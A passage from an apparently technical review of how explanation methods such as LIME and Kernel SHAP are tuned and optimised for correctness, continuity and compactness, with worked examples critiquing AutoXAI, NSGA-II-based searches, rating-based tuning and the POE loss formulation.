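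In the diabetes example, the physician and a data scientist set the weights to 1 for continuity, 2 for correctness and 0.5 for compactness. They ran 25 rounds of Bayesian optimisation. For LIME, the search covered the numbers of features and samples. For Kernel SHAP, it also covered L1 regularisation. The settings in the ranking did not include LIME's kernel width or Kernel SHAP's background data, although both can change an explanation completely.

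AutoXAI also picks one group of settings for the whole dataset, whereas OptiLIME picks a kernel width for each patient. AutoXAI's explanations are therefore the same length for a patient whose prediction depends on one measurement and a patient whose prediction depends on six.

### The ranking on the Diabetes data

The Diabetes dataset has the physician's ten measurements for 442 patients. Cugny and colleagues list three versions of each explainer, with one, three and five features:

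| Explainer | Features | Samples | Continuity | Correctness | Compactness | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 1 | 3,656 | 0.727 | 0.833 | 1.351 | 1.023 |
| LIME | 3 | 8,782 | 0.703 | 0.991 | 0.745 | 1.019 |
| LIME | 5 | 5,392 | 0.682 | 1.068 | 0.139 | 0.963 |
| Kernel SHAP | 1 | 1,304 | 0.310 | −0.924 | 1.351 | −0.287 |
| Kernel SHAP | 3 | 1,571 | −0.319 | −0.975 | 0.745 | −0.633 |
| Kernel SHAP | 5 | 1,148 | 0.014 | −1.000 | 0.139 | −0.639 |

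The top total is

$$\frac{0.727 + 2\times 0.833 + 0.5\times 1.351}{3} = 1.023$$

The one-feature LIME explanation is at least as good as every Kernel SHAP explanation on all three properties, so no choice of weights could put Kernel SHAP first here. Choosing among the three LIME explanations involves a trade-off, because longer ones are more correct but shorter ones are more compact and slightly more continuous.

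The physician gave correctness the largest weight, yet the winner is the least correct of the three LIME explanations. This can happen because a property's influence depends on both its weight and how much its scores vary. Among the LIME explanations, correctness varies by 0.235, which becomes 0.47 when multiplied by its weight of 2. Compactness varies by 1.212, which becomes 0.61 with its weight of 0.5. Compactness therefore has the most influence on the length, even though it has the smallest weight.

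The top two totals differ by only 0.004, so a small change in one weight reverses them. Changing one weight at a time and leaving the other two as they were gives the following winners among the listed explanations:

| Weight changed | One feature wins | Three features win | Five features win |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness (was 2) | below 2.07 | 2.07 to 4.21 | above 4.21 |
| Compactness (was 0.5) | above 0.48 | 0.22 to 0.48 | below 0.22 |
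| Continuity (was 1) | above 0.54 | below 0.54 | never |

Few physicians could say whether correctness deserves a weight of 2 or 2.1, but the answer decides whether the explanation shows one measurement or three. (Explanations with two or four features might win for some of these weights, but they aren't in the published extract.)

Cugny and colleagues regard the number of features as a subjective choice that requires looking at the explanations. They show the physician LIME explanations of different lengths for one patient, rather than asking the physician to accept the top row. This is sensible, and it makes the compactness weight largely unnecessary. The user can set the number of features directly, so AutoXAI could find the best explanation of each length using only the other two properties and let the physician choose among them.

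### The scale depends on what else the search tried

In the compactness column for the Diabetes data, each extra feature lowers the scaled score by 0.303, so one unit on the scale equals 3.3 features. A score of zero corresponds to about 5.5 features. This is consistent with subtracting the average of the trials and dividing by their standard deviation, though Cugny and colleagues describe the scaling only in general terms.

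On the Pima data, the second dataset, each extra feature lowers the scaled score by 0.407, about a third more than on the Diabetes data, although the weight is still 0.5. The user didn't choose this difference, which probably comes from the explanation lengths that the two searches happened to try. If the lengths tried on the Diabetes data had varied by 4 per cent more, with the other scores unchanged, each feature would have lowered the score slightly less and the three-feature explanation would have scored highest.

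Explanations that have no chance of winning can also change the winner. LIME and Kernel SHAP share a scale, since a one-feature explanation scores 1.351 for either. Kernel SHAP's correctness scores are far below LIME's, and this stretches the correctness scale so much that the three LIME explanations look almost equally correct. Standardising the listed scores again, first with all six explanations and then with LIME's three alone, gives these totals with the same weights:

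| LIME explanation | Total, scaled with Kernel SHAP | Total, scaled without it |
|---|---|---|
| One feature | 1.09 | −0.27 |
| Three features | 0.98 | 0.17 |
| Five features | 0.81 | 0.11 |

Without Kernel SHAP, the three-feature explanation wins and the previous winner comes last, even though the LIME explanations and the user's preferences haven't changed. Rescaling each property to run from 0 to 1 gives the same reversal. This calculation shows how easily the recommendation could change, but not what AutoXAI would have recommended without Kernel SHAP, because it uses six explanations and not every trial.

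The scale can also change during the search. If the first three trials show four, five and six features, a one-feature explanation would be 4.9 standard deviations better than average on compactness, compared with 1.351 on the final scale. Unless AutoXAI recalculates earlier totals as the scale changes, the optimiser learns from totals that aren't comparable.

Fixed reference points would avoid these problems. For instance, the user could decide before the search that one extra feature is as bad as a 5 per cent increase in infidelity. The meaning of this trade-off doesn't depend on the other trials, and the physician can disagree with it.

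### The Pima data have no conflict at the top

The Pima dataset has eight features, and the neural network predicts whether a patient has diabetes. With the same weights, AutoXAI gave this ranking:

| Explainer | Features | Samples | Continuity | Correctness | Compactness | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 1 | 5,347 | 0.744 | 1.435 | 1.243 | 1.412 |
| Kernel SHAP | 1 | 509 | 0.575 | 1.325 | 1.243 | 1.282 |
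| LIME | 3 | 8,329 | 0.633 | 0.117 | 0.430 | 0.361 |
| Kernel SHAP | 3 | 713 | 0.339 | −0.014 | 0.430 | 0.176 |
| Kernel SHAP | 5 | 537 | 0.262 | 0.070 | −0.383 | 0.070 |
| LIME | 5 | 7,023 | 0.599 | −0.481 | −0.383 | −0.185 |

The one-feature LIME explanation has the best continuity and correctness and ties for the best compactness, so it has a better weighted score than the other five for any positive weights.

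Correctness and continuity do conflict if the physician insists on five features. LIME's explanation is more continuous, and Kernel SHAP's is more correct. With a weight of 1 on continuity, Kernel SHAP scores higher overall when the weight on correctness is above 0.61.

It is odd that the longer LIME explanations are less correct. In the earlier example with three slopes, dropping a feature always raised infidelity. To see how the opposite can happen, take a linear model with slopes $\beta_i$, an attribution $\phi$, and independent noise on each feature with mean zero and variance $s^2$. Infidelity is then

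$$s^2\sum_i(\phi_i-\beta_i)^2$$

Leaving feature $i$ out sets $\phi_i$ to zero, and its term in the infidelity becomes $\beta_i^2 s^2$. Including the feature therefore lowers infidelity only if $\phi_i$ lies between 0 and $2\beta_i$, meaning that the attribution has the same sign as the slope and is less than twice its size.

Judging by the Pima scores, many attributions were probably outside this range. If so, the one-feature explanation may have scored best because it contained the fewest badly scaled numbers, and an explanation with no features might have scored even better. A tuner can check for this by including the all-zero explanation as a baseline. If it has lower infidelity than the real explanations, the metric and the attributions probably measure different things.

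### Does LIME really beat Kernel SHAP on the Diabetes data?

Cugny and colleagues found that Kernel SHAP had higher infidelity than LIME on the Diabetes data in every setting they tried, and that its infidelity varied little between settings. They suggest that Kernel SHAP's use of Shapley values causes the higher infidelity, since both methods fit a linear surrogate. They hypothesize that the neural network makes little use of relationships between features, or uses them in a different way from the one Kernel SHAP detects.

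But Kernel SHAP can score badly even when the model has no such relationships. The model $f = 4a + 3b + c$ is additive, yet its exact Shapley values had an infidelity of $6.5s^2$, because noise-based infidelity gives better scores to slopes and Kernel SHAP returns contributions. The same mismatch could explain the Diabetes result, if LIME's coefficients there were slopes.

That depends on whether LIME bins numerical features. According to LIME's documentation, the default for tables is to divide each one into quartiles. The surrogate's input for each feature is then only whether a sample falls in the same quartile as the patient. The coefficient compares the model's average output inside that quartile with its average output outside it, so it depends on which quartile the patient is in. For a standardised, normally distributed measurement with a slope of 4, the coefficients from the top quartile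 to the bottom are about 6.8, 1.7, −1.7 and −6.8. With binning turned off, LIME returns the slope per standard deviation, which is 4 for every patient.

For a linear model with independent features of this kind, the average contribution of each feature to infidelity is as follows, in units of $\beta_i^2 s^2$:

| What the explanation shows for the feature | Average contribution to infidelity |
|---|---|
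| LIME's coefficient, binning off | 0 |
| Nothing | 1 |
| Kernel SHAP's contribution | 2 |
| LIME's coefficient, default binning | 2.5 |

If the features have a standard deviation of $\sigma$ instead of 1, the four numbers become $(\sigma-1)^2$, $1$, $1+\sigma^2$ and $1+1.53\sigma^2$. Whatever the units, LIME therefore beats Kernel SHAP with binning off and loses to it with binning on. A user could reverse the ranking by changing only this LIME setting.

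In the ranking, Cugny and colleagues list only the number of features and the number of samples as LIME's settings, so they don't show there whether it used binning. Their Diabetes scores look more like those of LIME without binning. As the explanation gets longer, LIME's correctness rises from 0.833 to 1.068, as expected for slopes. With default binning, it should have fallen. Kernel SHAP's correctness does fall slightly, from −0.924 to −1.000, as expected from the table for contributions. This evidence is only suggestive, because the network isn't exactly linear and the three explanations of each kind also differ in their other settings.

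Units might explain the Pima scores as well. Blood glucose in that dataset has a standard deviation of about 30 units, so the slope per standard deviation is about 30 times the slope per unit. If the columns kept their original units, both explainers would give such measurements values far too large for the metric, and showing more of them would raise infidelity. The two methods would also score almost equally, since $(\sigma-1)^2$ and $1+\sigma^2$ are 841 and 901 when $\sigma$ is 30. Cugny and colleagues do report that LIME and Kernel SHAP had equivalent fidelity on Pima.

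The continuity scores also favour slopes over contributions, as in the earlier example. Cugny and colleagues cite Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola's finding that Kernel SHAP was less robust than LIME on average on three other datasets, but that comparison doesn't remove the difference between slopes and contributions.

A fairer test would first convert both attributions into the same quantity. At least for a nearly linear model, multiplying each LIME slope by the difference between the patient's feature value and the background average turns it into a contribution. A removal-based infidelity could then score both methods. If Kernel SHAP still did worse, the explainer would be a more likely cause than the metric.

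Kernel SHAP also had less to gain from the search. More samples stop helping once their number reaches the number of coalitions, which is 1,022 on the Diabetes data and 254 on Pima. All the listed sample counts are above these limits, so the sample count probably had no effect on those explanations. That left only the number of features and the regularisation to tune. Ten possible numbers of features and the three regularisation options in the tables give 30 combinations, and a search of 25 rounds could have tried nearly all of them without a model to guide it.

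### An explanation that no weights select

Each of the three LIME explanations on the Diabetes data can get the highest score under suitable weights, because correctness improves less as more features are added. Going from one feature to three adds 0.158, and going from three to five adds 0.077.

Suppose instead that the three-feature explanation had a correctness of 0.940. It would still be non-dominated, since it would be more correct than the one-feature explanation and more compact than the five-feature one. But averaging the scores of those two explanations gives 0.7045 for continuity, 0.9505 for correctness and 0.745 for compactness. The three-feature explanation would score 0.703, 0.940 and 0.745, which is no better than the average on any property. For any positive weights, at least one of the other two explanations would therefore have a higher total, so AutoXAI would never recommend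 three features.

Another way of combining the scores can select such options. It multiplies each explanation's shortfall from the best score on each property by that property's weight, then selects the explanation whose largest weighted shortfall is smallest. With weights of 1 for continuity, 1 for correctness and 0.15 for compactness, the largest weighted shortfalls are 0.235 for one feature, 0.128 for three and 0.182 for five, so it selects the explanation with three features. This method still needs weights and a common scale.

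A weighted sum also lets a good score on one property make up for a poor score on another. If a physician needs correctness most, a minimum level of correctness expresses that need better than a weight of 2. Among the actual LIME explanations, the shortest with a correctness of at least 0.9 has three features. But 0.9 has no fixed meaning on AutoXAI's scale, so the threshold should be on the raw infidelity.

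### Scoring in one second instead of eight minutes

Scoring continuity takes a lot of computation because AutoXAI has to search for each patient's worst neighbour and generate an explanation for every neighbour it tries. Cugny and colleagues tested two shortcuts on the Diabetes data, using LIME with its default settings on a laptop. Early stopping ends the scoring once the average hardly changes from one explanation to the next. Information sharing reuses results from earlier rounds, namely the worst neighbours for continuity, and the altered inputs and the model's outputs for infidelity. In the table, scores closer to zero are better, and the ± figures are standard deviations.

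| Shortcut | Continuity: seconds | Continuity: raw score | Infidelity: seconds | Infidelity: raw score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 488.04 | −70.67 ± 0.64 | 11.84 | −5.29 ± 0.06 |
| Early stopping | 17.45 | −67.41 ± 3.26 | 0.46 | −5.00 ± 0.78 |
| Information sharing | 34.15 | −69.22 ± 2.24 | 9.32 | −5.40 ± 0.12 |
| Both | 1.22 | −67.62 ± 3.12 | 0.35 | −5.48 ± 0.60 |

Together, the shortcuts make continuity scoring 400 times as fast, so 25 rounds would take about 30 seconds instead of nearly three and a half hours. Few users would run the search if it took that long.

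The shortcuts make the scores less accurate. With both shortcuts, the standard deviation of the infidelity score is ten times as large, at about 11 per cent of the score. The continuity score also looks about 4 per cent better than without them. Some of this difference may be chance, but reusing old neighbours should make the score look better. The neighbour with the largest change under one group of settings may not have the largest change under another, so AutoXAI can miss the true maximum. Settings tried later in the search may then look more continuous than settings for which AutoXAI searched directly.

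The diabetes search used both shortcuts, so the order of its top two explanations probably isn't reliable. Lowering the winner's scaled correctness by 0.006 would put the three-feature explanation first. Sharing altered inputs between rounds should cancel part of the noise when AutoXAI compares two explanations, but early stopping can still end their scoring at different points. A user could keep the shortcuts for the search and then rescore the best few explanations without them, which would take a little over eight minutes per explanation.

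### Choosing example messages for a spam filter

Cugny and colleagues also applied AutoXAI to explanations made of examples instead of features. In their scenario, a security manager wants to know what kinds of message a spam filter gets wrong, and AutoXAI chooses a few typical ones. It scores the examples on how well they cover the data, how different they are from one another, and how few there are, with weights of 2, 1 and 2.

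K-medoids, which clusters the messages and represents each group by its most central member, ranked first with 16 examples. When Cugny and colleagues allowed at most five examples, its scaled coverage fell from 0.904 to −0.444, and it fell behind MMD-critic, which selects examples to match the overall distribution of the data.

Coverage and brevity conflict here because the coverage metric is based on the average distance from each message to its nearest example, and adding an example can never increase that distance. There is no similar guarantee when adding a feature to an attribution, as the Pima scores show. Cugny and colleagues warn that using too few examples can leave out the rarer kinds of message, so a manager who reads only five may never see one of the filter's less common mistakes.

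## Searching for a set of non-dominated explanations

AutoXAI needs its weights before the search starts, when the physician hasn't yet seen how much favoring one property will worsen the others. The alternative is to find many non-dominated explanations first and let the physician choose among them.

With ten measurements, a computer can try all 1,024 sets of features that an explanation could show. An image divided into 50 patches has $2^{50}$ possible sets, or about $10^{15}$, which is too many to try, so finding the front requires a search. Genetic algorithms suit this task because they improve a whole population of candidates at once, and the final population can cover the front.

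### How NSGA-II works

NSGA-II, short for Non-dominated Sorting Genetic Algorithm II, works like this when each candidate is a string of ones and zeros that records which features to show:

1. **Population.** It creates $N$ random candidates and scores each one on every property.
2. **Variation.** It picks parents by drawing two candidates at random and keeping the better one. It cuts two parents at the same place and swaps their tails (crossover), and it flips a few digits in other candidates (mutation). The new candidates join the old ones.
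3. **Non-dominated sorting.** Candidates that no other candidate dominates form the first front. NSGA-II sets them aside, finds the non-dominated candidates among the rest, and calls these the second front. It continues until every candidate has a front.
4. **Crowding distance.** Within each front, it measures how far apart each candidate's two neighbours are on each property, divides by the front's range on that property, and adds up the results. The candidates at the ends get an infinite distance.
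5. **Selection.** It keeps the best $N$ candidates, taking earlier fronts first and preferring larger crowding distances within a front. Then it returns to step 2.

Take the model $f = 4a + 3b + c$ again, with noise-based infidelity and the number of features as the two scores to minimise. Suppose that $N$ is three and that variation has increased the pool to five:

| Code | Explanation | Infidelity | Features | Front | Crowding distance | Kept |
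|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 111 | (4, 3, 1) | 0 | 3 | 1 | ∞ | yes |
| 110 | (4, 3, 0) | $s^2$ | 2 | 1 | 1.05 | no |
| 100 | (4, 0, 0) | $10s^2$ | 1 | 1 | 1.63 | yes |
| 000 | (0, 0, 0) | $26s^2$ | 0 | 1 | ∞ | yes |
| 101 | (4, 0, 1) | $9s^2$ | 2 | 2 | – | no |

The last candidate is in the second front because $(4, 3, 0)$ is equally short and more correct. That leaves four candidates for three places. The neighbours of $(4, 3, 0)$ are 10 units of infidelity and two features apart, so its crowding distance is $10/26 + 2/3 = 1.05$. The crowding distance of $(4, 0, 0)$ is $25/26 + 2/3 = 1.63$.

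NSGA-II therefore discards the two-feature explanation, which many physicians would choose, and keeps the empty one. Crossover can bring the two-feature explanation back, since cutting 111 and 000 after the second digit gives 110 and 001, but the next round of selection would discard it again. Crowding distance spreads the surviving explanations along the front regardless of which are useful. The population therefore has to be larger than the number of trade-offs the user might want to see.

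### Evolving the explaining model

Bhatt and colleagues optimised one property at a time and left a joint search to future work. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2024) proposed such a search, called MOFAE, in *Multi-objective Feature Attribution Explanation For Explainable Machine Learning*. MOFAE's three objectives are high faithfulness, low sensitivity and low complexity, which correspond to correctness, continuity and compactness.

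MOFAE constructs an explaining model rather than tuning LIME or Kernel SHAP. *Feature Attribution Explanation Based on Multi-Objective Evolutionary Learning* (Wang, Huang and Yao, 2024), a short summary of the work, defines this construction as the learning problem. The search is therefore not limited to explanations that some choice of kernel width or background data could produce.

Evolving a model that produces attributions also makes continuity easier to define. Continuity depends on which explanations similar inputs would get, so a single list of numbers has none. Tadesse, Hüyük and colleagues (2024) point out in *Transparent Trade-offs between Properties of Explanations* that optimising continuity for even one input means assigning explanations to many others. The evolved model can supply those explanations.

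Wang and colleagues compared MOFAE with six attribution methods on eight datasets. They report that it gave more faithful, less sensitive and less complex explanations, with a wider range of trade-offs. However, MOFAE optimised the same kinds of properties that the comparison measured. A set of explanations is also more likely to score well than a single explanation, because its best scores on the three properties can come from three different members. The most convincing evidence would be a single MOFAE explanation that scores better than another method's explanation on all three properties.

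Tadesse and colleagues, who propose a competing method, object that MOFAE gives the user little control. Because the search is random, a user can't aim at a particular balance or adjust an explanation slightly. Someone who wants an option between two neighbours on the front may have to run the search again, and it might not find one.

The front also depends on how the search measures faithfulness. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) lists several measures that are not equivalent, including the fall in the prediction after removing the top features and the gap between the attributions' sum and the change in output. The difference can be large even for a linear model. The next table uses the earlier patient with 0.5 on all three features and a baseline of 0. It compares fronts based on the Lipschitz ratio, the number of features and infidelity under either random noise or random removal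 of features.

| Explanation | Lipschitz ratio | Features | Infidelity, noise | On that front | Infidelity, removal | On that front |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 3, 1) | 0 | 3 | 0 | yes | 5.625 | no |
| (4, 3, 0) | 0 | 2 | $s^2$ | yes | 3.875 | no |
| (4, 0, 0) | 0 | 1 | $10s^2$ | yes | 1.625 | yes |
| (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 | $26s^2$ | yes | 5.625 | yes |
| (2, 1.5, 0.5) | 4 | 3 | $6.5s^2$ | no | 0 | yes |

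With removal as the measure, the front now includes the exact Shapley values in the last row. It no longer includes the full list of slopes, because the list's error is no lower than that of an explanation with no features. The user of a front therefore still has to choose a measure.

### MOGAE: showing parts of a leaf

Nematzadeh, García-Nieto and colleagues (2025), in *Model-agnostic local explanation*, used NSGA-II to explain a neural network that sorts images of citrus leaves into three diseases and a healthy class. The network classified 95 per cent of 59 test images correctly. Their method, MOGAE, looks for a few patches of the image that are enough for the network to recognise the class:

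1. It divides the image into five large patches and tries all 31 non-empty combinations. It keeps the one with the best weighted sum of brevity (weight 0.2) and the predicted probability of the correct class (weight 0.8).
2. It divides the image again, this time into 50 small patches. NSGA-II searches for sets with few visible patches and a high probability for the correct class.
3. From the images on the front, it takes those that the network still classifies correctly and holds a majority vote on each part of the image.
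4. It removes anything that lies outside the large patches chosen in step 1.

The objectives in step 2 are compactness and a form of correctness close to sufficiency. MOGAE has no objective for stability.

Ordinary mutation flips 10 per cent of the digits. If the best probability on the front stays the same for ten generations, MOGAE switches many patches on or off instead. Without this addition, the best probability on the front was a sixth of the original image's probability for one leaf and a twenty-sixth for another. The set that NSGA-II returns can therefore be far from the true front, and the user can't directly check whether it is.

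Nematzadeh and colleagues tested one image from each class and averaged three runs. They scored each explanation by its distance from the area agricultural experts had marked, where 0 is a perfect match and 1 means no overlap. EGAE, the group's earlier method, runs a single-objective genetic algorithm several times with different numbers of patches, then takes a vote. LIME used as many altered images as MOGAE.

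| Image | LIME | EGAE | MOGAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black spot | 0.64 | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| Canker | 0.89 | 0.23 | 0.25 |
| Greening | 0.82 | 0.35 | 0.13 |
| Healthy | 0.95 | 0.53 | 0.52 |

MOGAE did much better than LIME, but so did EGAE, so the table is little evidence that the second objective helped. The score also measures coherence, since it compares the explanation with what experts see rather than what the network uses. The experts couldn't mark any particular area on the healthy leaf, so the last row is hard to interpret. In a similar test on skin lesions, Nematzadeh and colleagues set LIME to show all 100 patches, so that test shows little about how a short LIME explanation would have done.

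Nematzadeh and colleagues present the removal of LIME's settings as a major advantage. The user no longer chooses the number of samples or features, and the search adjusts how much of the image to show. But MOGAE has settings of its own, including the two patch counts, the weights in step 1, the population size (35), the number of generations (100) and the rates of crossover and mutation. They chose some of these by experiment on their own data.

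Because of the vote in step 3, the user also never sees the front. Suppose three images on the front show patch 1, patches 2 and 3, and patches 4, 5 and 6. No patch has a majority, so the vote returns a blank image, although each of the three images was enough for the network. Something similar could happen with the canker leaf, where the experts marked two diseased areas. One run of MOGAE found the first area, and the other two found the second. A physician looking at such an image would want to know that either area is enough, but the vote can hide this even when the front shows it.

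### Asking people to rate the explanations

*Interactive Personalization of Classifiers for Explainability using Multi-Objective Bayesian Optimization* (Chandramouli, Zhu and Oulasvirta, 2023) uses human ratings of explanations and a network's accuracy as its two objectives. Twelve students and staff at Aalto University rated Kernel SHAP explanations of the network, which recognises breeds of cats and dogs.

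The search varied the network's dropout rate and learning rate, and the explainer's sigma, which sets how much the software blurs an image before dividing it into patches. Each trial required about ten minutes of training and a new round of ratings, so a search with thousands of trials was impossible. Multi-objective Bayesian optimisation needs far fewer. It selects the trial with the largest expected extension of the front, allowing for noise in the ratings.

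Participants completed 20 rounds with each of two sets of 12 images, one of only Chihuahuas and the other of three dog breeds. They gave every explanation three separate scores from 1 to 10, for how well it covered the animal's body, covered the features they considered most distinctive, and avoided the background. Each person gave 1,440 scores in total and spent about seven hours on the whole study.

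On most participants' fronts, a drop of up to 2 per cent in accuracy, from about 97 per cent, brought a gain of around two points out of ten. A couple of fronts had only one or two options.

Chandramouli and colleagues then checked the results on 40 new images, without telling participants which settings had produced which explanation. Participants rated the explanations clearly higher when both the network and sigma were personalised than when the network was tuned only for accuracy and the experimenter chose sigma. In a second test, which kept the accuracy-tuned network and personalised only sigma, participants rated the explanations higher than those made with the default sigma on the breeds used in tuning, but about the same on other breeds. Their rankings in this test showed no significant preference. Most of the gain therefore probably came from changing the network, though the two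 tests had different baselines.

This difference matters because explanations that highlight the animal get higher ratings. If the network relies on the background, a correct explanation should get a low rating. Retraining can legitimately raise the rating by making the network rely on the animal. But with a fixed network, changing sigma can only change the explanation, so a higher rating is no evidence that the explanation has become more correct. Anyone who uses ratings for tuning should therefore measure correctness separately.

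### Tuning the model until explainers agree

*Tuning for Trustworthiness* (Hinterleitner and Bartz-Beielstein, 2025) also retrains the model, but replaces the human raters with a calculation. It looks for a network that predicts well and for which three attribution methods (Kernel SHAP, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT) rank the features in a similar order. Integrated Gradients adds up the model's slopes along a path from a baseline to the input, and DeepLIFT compares the network's internal activity at the baseline with its activity at the input. The agreement score is the average rank correlation between pairs of methods, where 1 means identical rankings.

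They tested the idea on California house prices, using eight features. Among 100 sampled configurations, the most accurate network had agreement of only about 0.35, but others exceeded 0.95 with little extra error. They ran three searches. The first minimised prediction error alone, and the second weighted error and agreement equally. The third converted each score to a desirability between 0 and 1 and took the geometric mean, so that a good score on one objective could not offset a very poor score on the other.

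| Search | Agreement, validation | Agreement, test | Error, validation | Error, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error only | 0.524 | 0.826 | 0.269 | 0.266 |
| Equal weights | 0.984 | 1.000 | 0.286 | 0.359 |
| Desirability | 0.984 | 0.984 | 0.267 | 0.346 |

On the validation data, which guided the search, increasing agreement seemed to reduce accuracy very little. On the test data, the two networks chosen for agreement had squared errors 35 and 30 per cent higher than the network chosen for accuracy. Hinterleitner and Bartz-Beielstein suggest that networks with high agreement may generalise better to unfamiliar data, but the test errors do not support this.

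They acknowledge that agreement between the methods does not show that the explanations are correct. Making the network closer to linear can easily raise agreement, because in a linear network all three methods give each feature its slope times its distance from the baseline. The two searches that rewarded agreement selected much shorter training (64 and 128 passes through the data, compared with 512), which might have produced simpler functions.

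The agreement score may also be fragile, because Hinterleitner and Bartz-Beielstein averaged each feature's attributions over all the houses before ranking the features. They had standardised the data and used zero as the baseline, so positive and negative contributions largely cancel. For a linear model, every average would be close to zero however much the feature mattered. This could help explain why one network's agreement score was 0.524 on the validation data and 0.826 on the test data.

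Retraining is reasonable while a hospital is still choosing its model. It can't explain a prediction that an existing model has made, because the new model may reach its prediction in a different way.

### Reading a front and choosing from it

A front shows how much improving one score worsens the others, but the house-price results show that this trade-off can look very different on new data. Users should therefore see scores from data that the search did not use.

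Noisy scores can put the wrong explanations on the front. With its shortcuts, AutoXAI's infidelity score had a standard deviation of about 11 per cent. If two explanations have the same length and one is truly 10 per cent worse, independent errors of that size would make the worse one look better about a quarter of the time, and it would then replace the better one on the front. A long search makes the problem worse because it selects lucky scores. Among 20 equally good explanations, the one with the best score would look about 20 per cent better than it is. Rescoring the final front with fresh samples would expose many of these false points, but it can't recover good explanations that the search has discarded.

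Adding properties can also make a front too large to use. If 100 options have unrelated scores, an average of about five are non-dominated with two properties, 14 with three and 28 with four. Even a meaningless fourth score would therefore roughly double the number of options the physician has to consider.

Someone still has to choose from the set, and the studies provide little evidence on whether users can do this well. MOGAE merges its front by a vote. Chandramouli and colleagues tested the settings with the highest ratings, or occasionally the second-highest, instead of asking participants to pick a trade-off. *Multi-criteria Rank-based Aggregation for Explainable AI* (Chatterjee, Colombo and Raimundo, 2025) uses multi-criteria ranking when explainers conflict on quality metrics. Ranking saves the user effort, but any rule that picks a winner depends on some judgement about how much each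 property matters.

Computing time limits how often anyone can run such a search. For one canker image divided into 100 patches, MOGAE evaluated 4,651 altered images and took 1,025 seconds, while LIME took 120 seconds for the same number of altered images. At that rate, MOGAE would take about 17 hours to explain all 59 test images. One search over an explainer's settings can serve many predictions, as in AutoXAI, but MOGAE has to run a new search for every image.

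## Optimising the explanation directly, and testing which property a task needs

Changing a kernel width or a sample count affects an explanation's properties only indirectly. Tadesse and colleagues argue that users should instead write the properties they want into a loss function and find the explanation that minimises it. Their method, POE (Property Optimized Explanations), has no explainer to tune because it solves for the attribution's entries directly.

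### A setting that doesn't do what users expect

One of their examples is SmoothGrad, an explainer that averages the model's slopes at random points near the input. A setting $\delta$ controls the spread of these points. Whether a larger $\delta$ makes explanations more stable and less exact depends on the model. The table shows the effect for three one-feature models, assuming SmoothGrad draws many points.

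| Model | Slope | Averaged slope | Effect of a larger $\delta$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x^3$ | $3x^2$ | $3x^2 + 3\delta^2$ | Less correct, no more stable |
| $e^x$ | $e^x$ | $e^{\delta^2/2}\,e^x$ | Less correct and less stable |
| $\sin x$ | $\cos x$ | $e^{-\delta^2/2}\cos x$ | Less correct, more stable |

For the cubic model, averaging adds the same amount to every explanation, so the difference between any two explanations doesn't change. For the exponential model, averaging multiplies every explanation by the same number, which is 1.65 when $\delta$ is 1, so the differences grow. Tadesse and colleagues found both effects in experiments with three-feature versions of these models. Increasing $\delta$ trades correctness for continuity only for the sine wave.

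### The properties as losses

POE defines a loss for each property. In the table, $w_n$ is the attribution for input $x_n$, and $g_n$ is the model's gradient at $x_n$.

| Property | Loss |
|---|---|
| Correctness, matching the slopes | $\sum_n \lVert w_n - g_n\rVert^2$ |
| Correctness, matching the output | $\sum_n (w_n^\top x_n - f(x_n))^2$ |
| Continuity, on average | $\sum_{n,m} S_{nm}\lVert w_n - w_m\rVert^2$ |
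| Continuity, in the worst case | $\sum_n \max_m \lVert w_n - w_m\rVert^2$ |
| Smoothness | $\sum_n\sum_{i,j} \tilde S_{ij}(w_{ni} - w_{nj})^2$ |
| Compactness | $\sum_n\sum_i \lvert w_{ni}\rvert$ |

$S_{nm}$ measures how similar two inputs are, and $\tilde S_{ij}$ how similar two features are. Smoothness means that similar features, such as neighbouring pixels, get similar attributions within one explanation. The user gives each loss a weight, and POE minimises the weighted sum.

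The two versions of correctness are different. For the model $f = 4a + 3b + c$ and a patient with 1 on every feature, the output is 8. The attribution $(0, 0, 8)$ matches this output perfectly, although it gives all the credit to the least important feature. Its absolute values add up to 8, the same as for the correct attribution $(4, 3, 1)$, so the compactness loss doesn't rule it out. Matching the output becomes informative only when a continuity loss forces one attribution to fit many inputs.

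Tadesse and colleagues write that no explanation can be best on faithfulness, robustness, smoothness and complexity at once unless the model is linear. Even with a linear model, only the conflict between correctness and continuity disappears, because shortening the explanation still makes it less correct.

### Two inputs

Suppose a model has one feature, and its slope is 4 at one input and 0 at another, similar input. Call the two explanations $w_1$ and $w_2$. The loss is the squared error plus $\lambda$ times the squared difference:

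$$(w_1-4)^2 + w_2^2 + \lambda(w_1-w_2)^2$$

Setting the derivatives to zero shows that the two explanations always average 2 and differ by $4/(1+2\lambda)$.

| $\lambda$ | Explanations | Squared error | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 and 0 | 0 | 16 |
| 0.25 | 3.33 and 0.67 | 0.89 | 7.11 |
| 1 | 2.67 and 1.33 | 3.56 | 1.78 |
| 4 | 2.22 and 1.78 | 6.32 | 0.20 |
| very large | 2 and 2 | 8 | 0 |

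(Tadesse and colleagues' sum counts each pair of inputs twice, so $\lambda = 1$ here is 0.5 in their formula.)

The first gains in stability add relatively little error. At $\lambda = 0.25$, the squared difference has fallen by more than half, with a squared error of 0.89. Removing the last 0.20 of squared difference adds 1.68 to the squared error. Unlike a kernel width, the weight $\lambda$ has a definite meaning in this trade-off. At the best explanation for a given $\lambda$, reducing the squared difference by a small amount raises the squared error by about $\lambda$ times that amount.

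AutoXAI's weighted sum could miss a non-dominated explanation because it chose from a limited set. Here any mixture of two attributions is also allowed, and the losses are convex, meaning that the loss of a mixture is never higher than the same mixture of the two attributions' losses. Each trade-off between the losses can therefore be reached with some choice of weights.

Tadesse and colleagues use the sum of absolute values instead of a count of features because the count is not convex, which makes it harder to minimise. The two can give different explanations. With slopes of $(4, 3, 1)$ and a penalty of 2 per unit of absolute value, the best attribution is $(3, 2, 0)$. The penalty removes $c$ but also reduces the other two attributions by 1 each, so the infidelity under random noise is $3s^2$. Removing only $c$ gives $(4, 3, 0)$, with an infidelity of $s^2$.

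### From two inputs to a whole clinic

If the physician has a fixed list of patients, POE can solve for all their explanations together. Both versions of correctness, average continuity and smoothness are all sums of squares, so they form a quadratic program, a standard problem with efficient solvers. The other two losses need helper variables:

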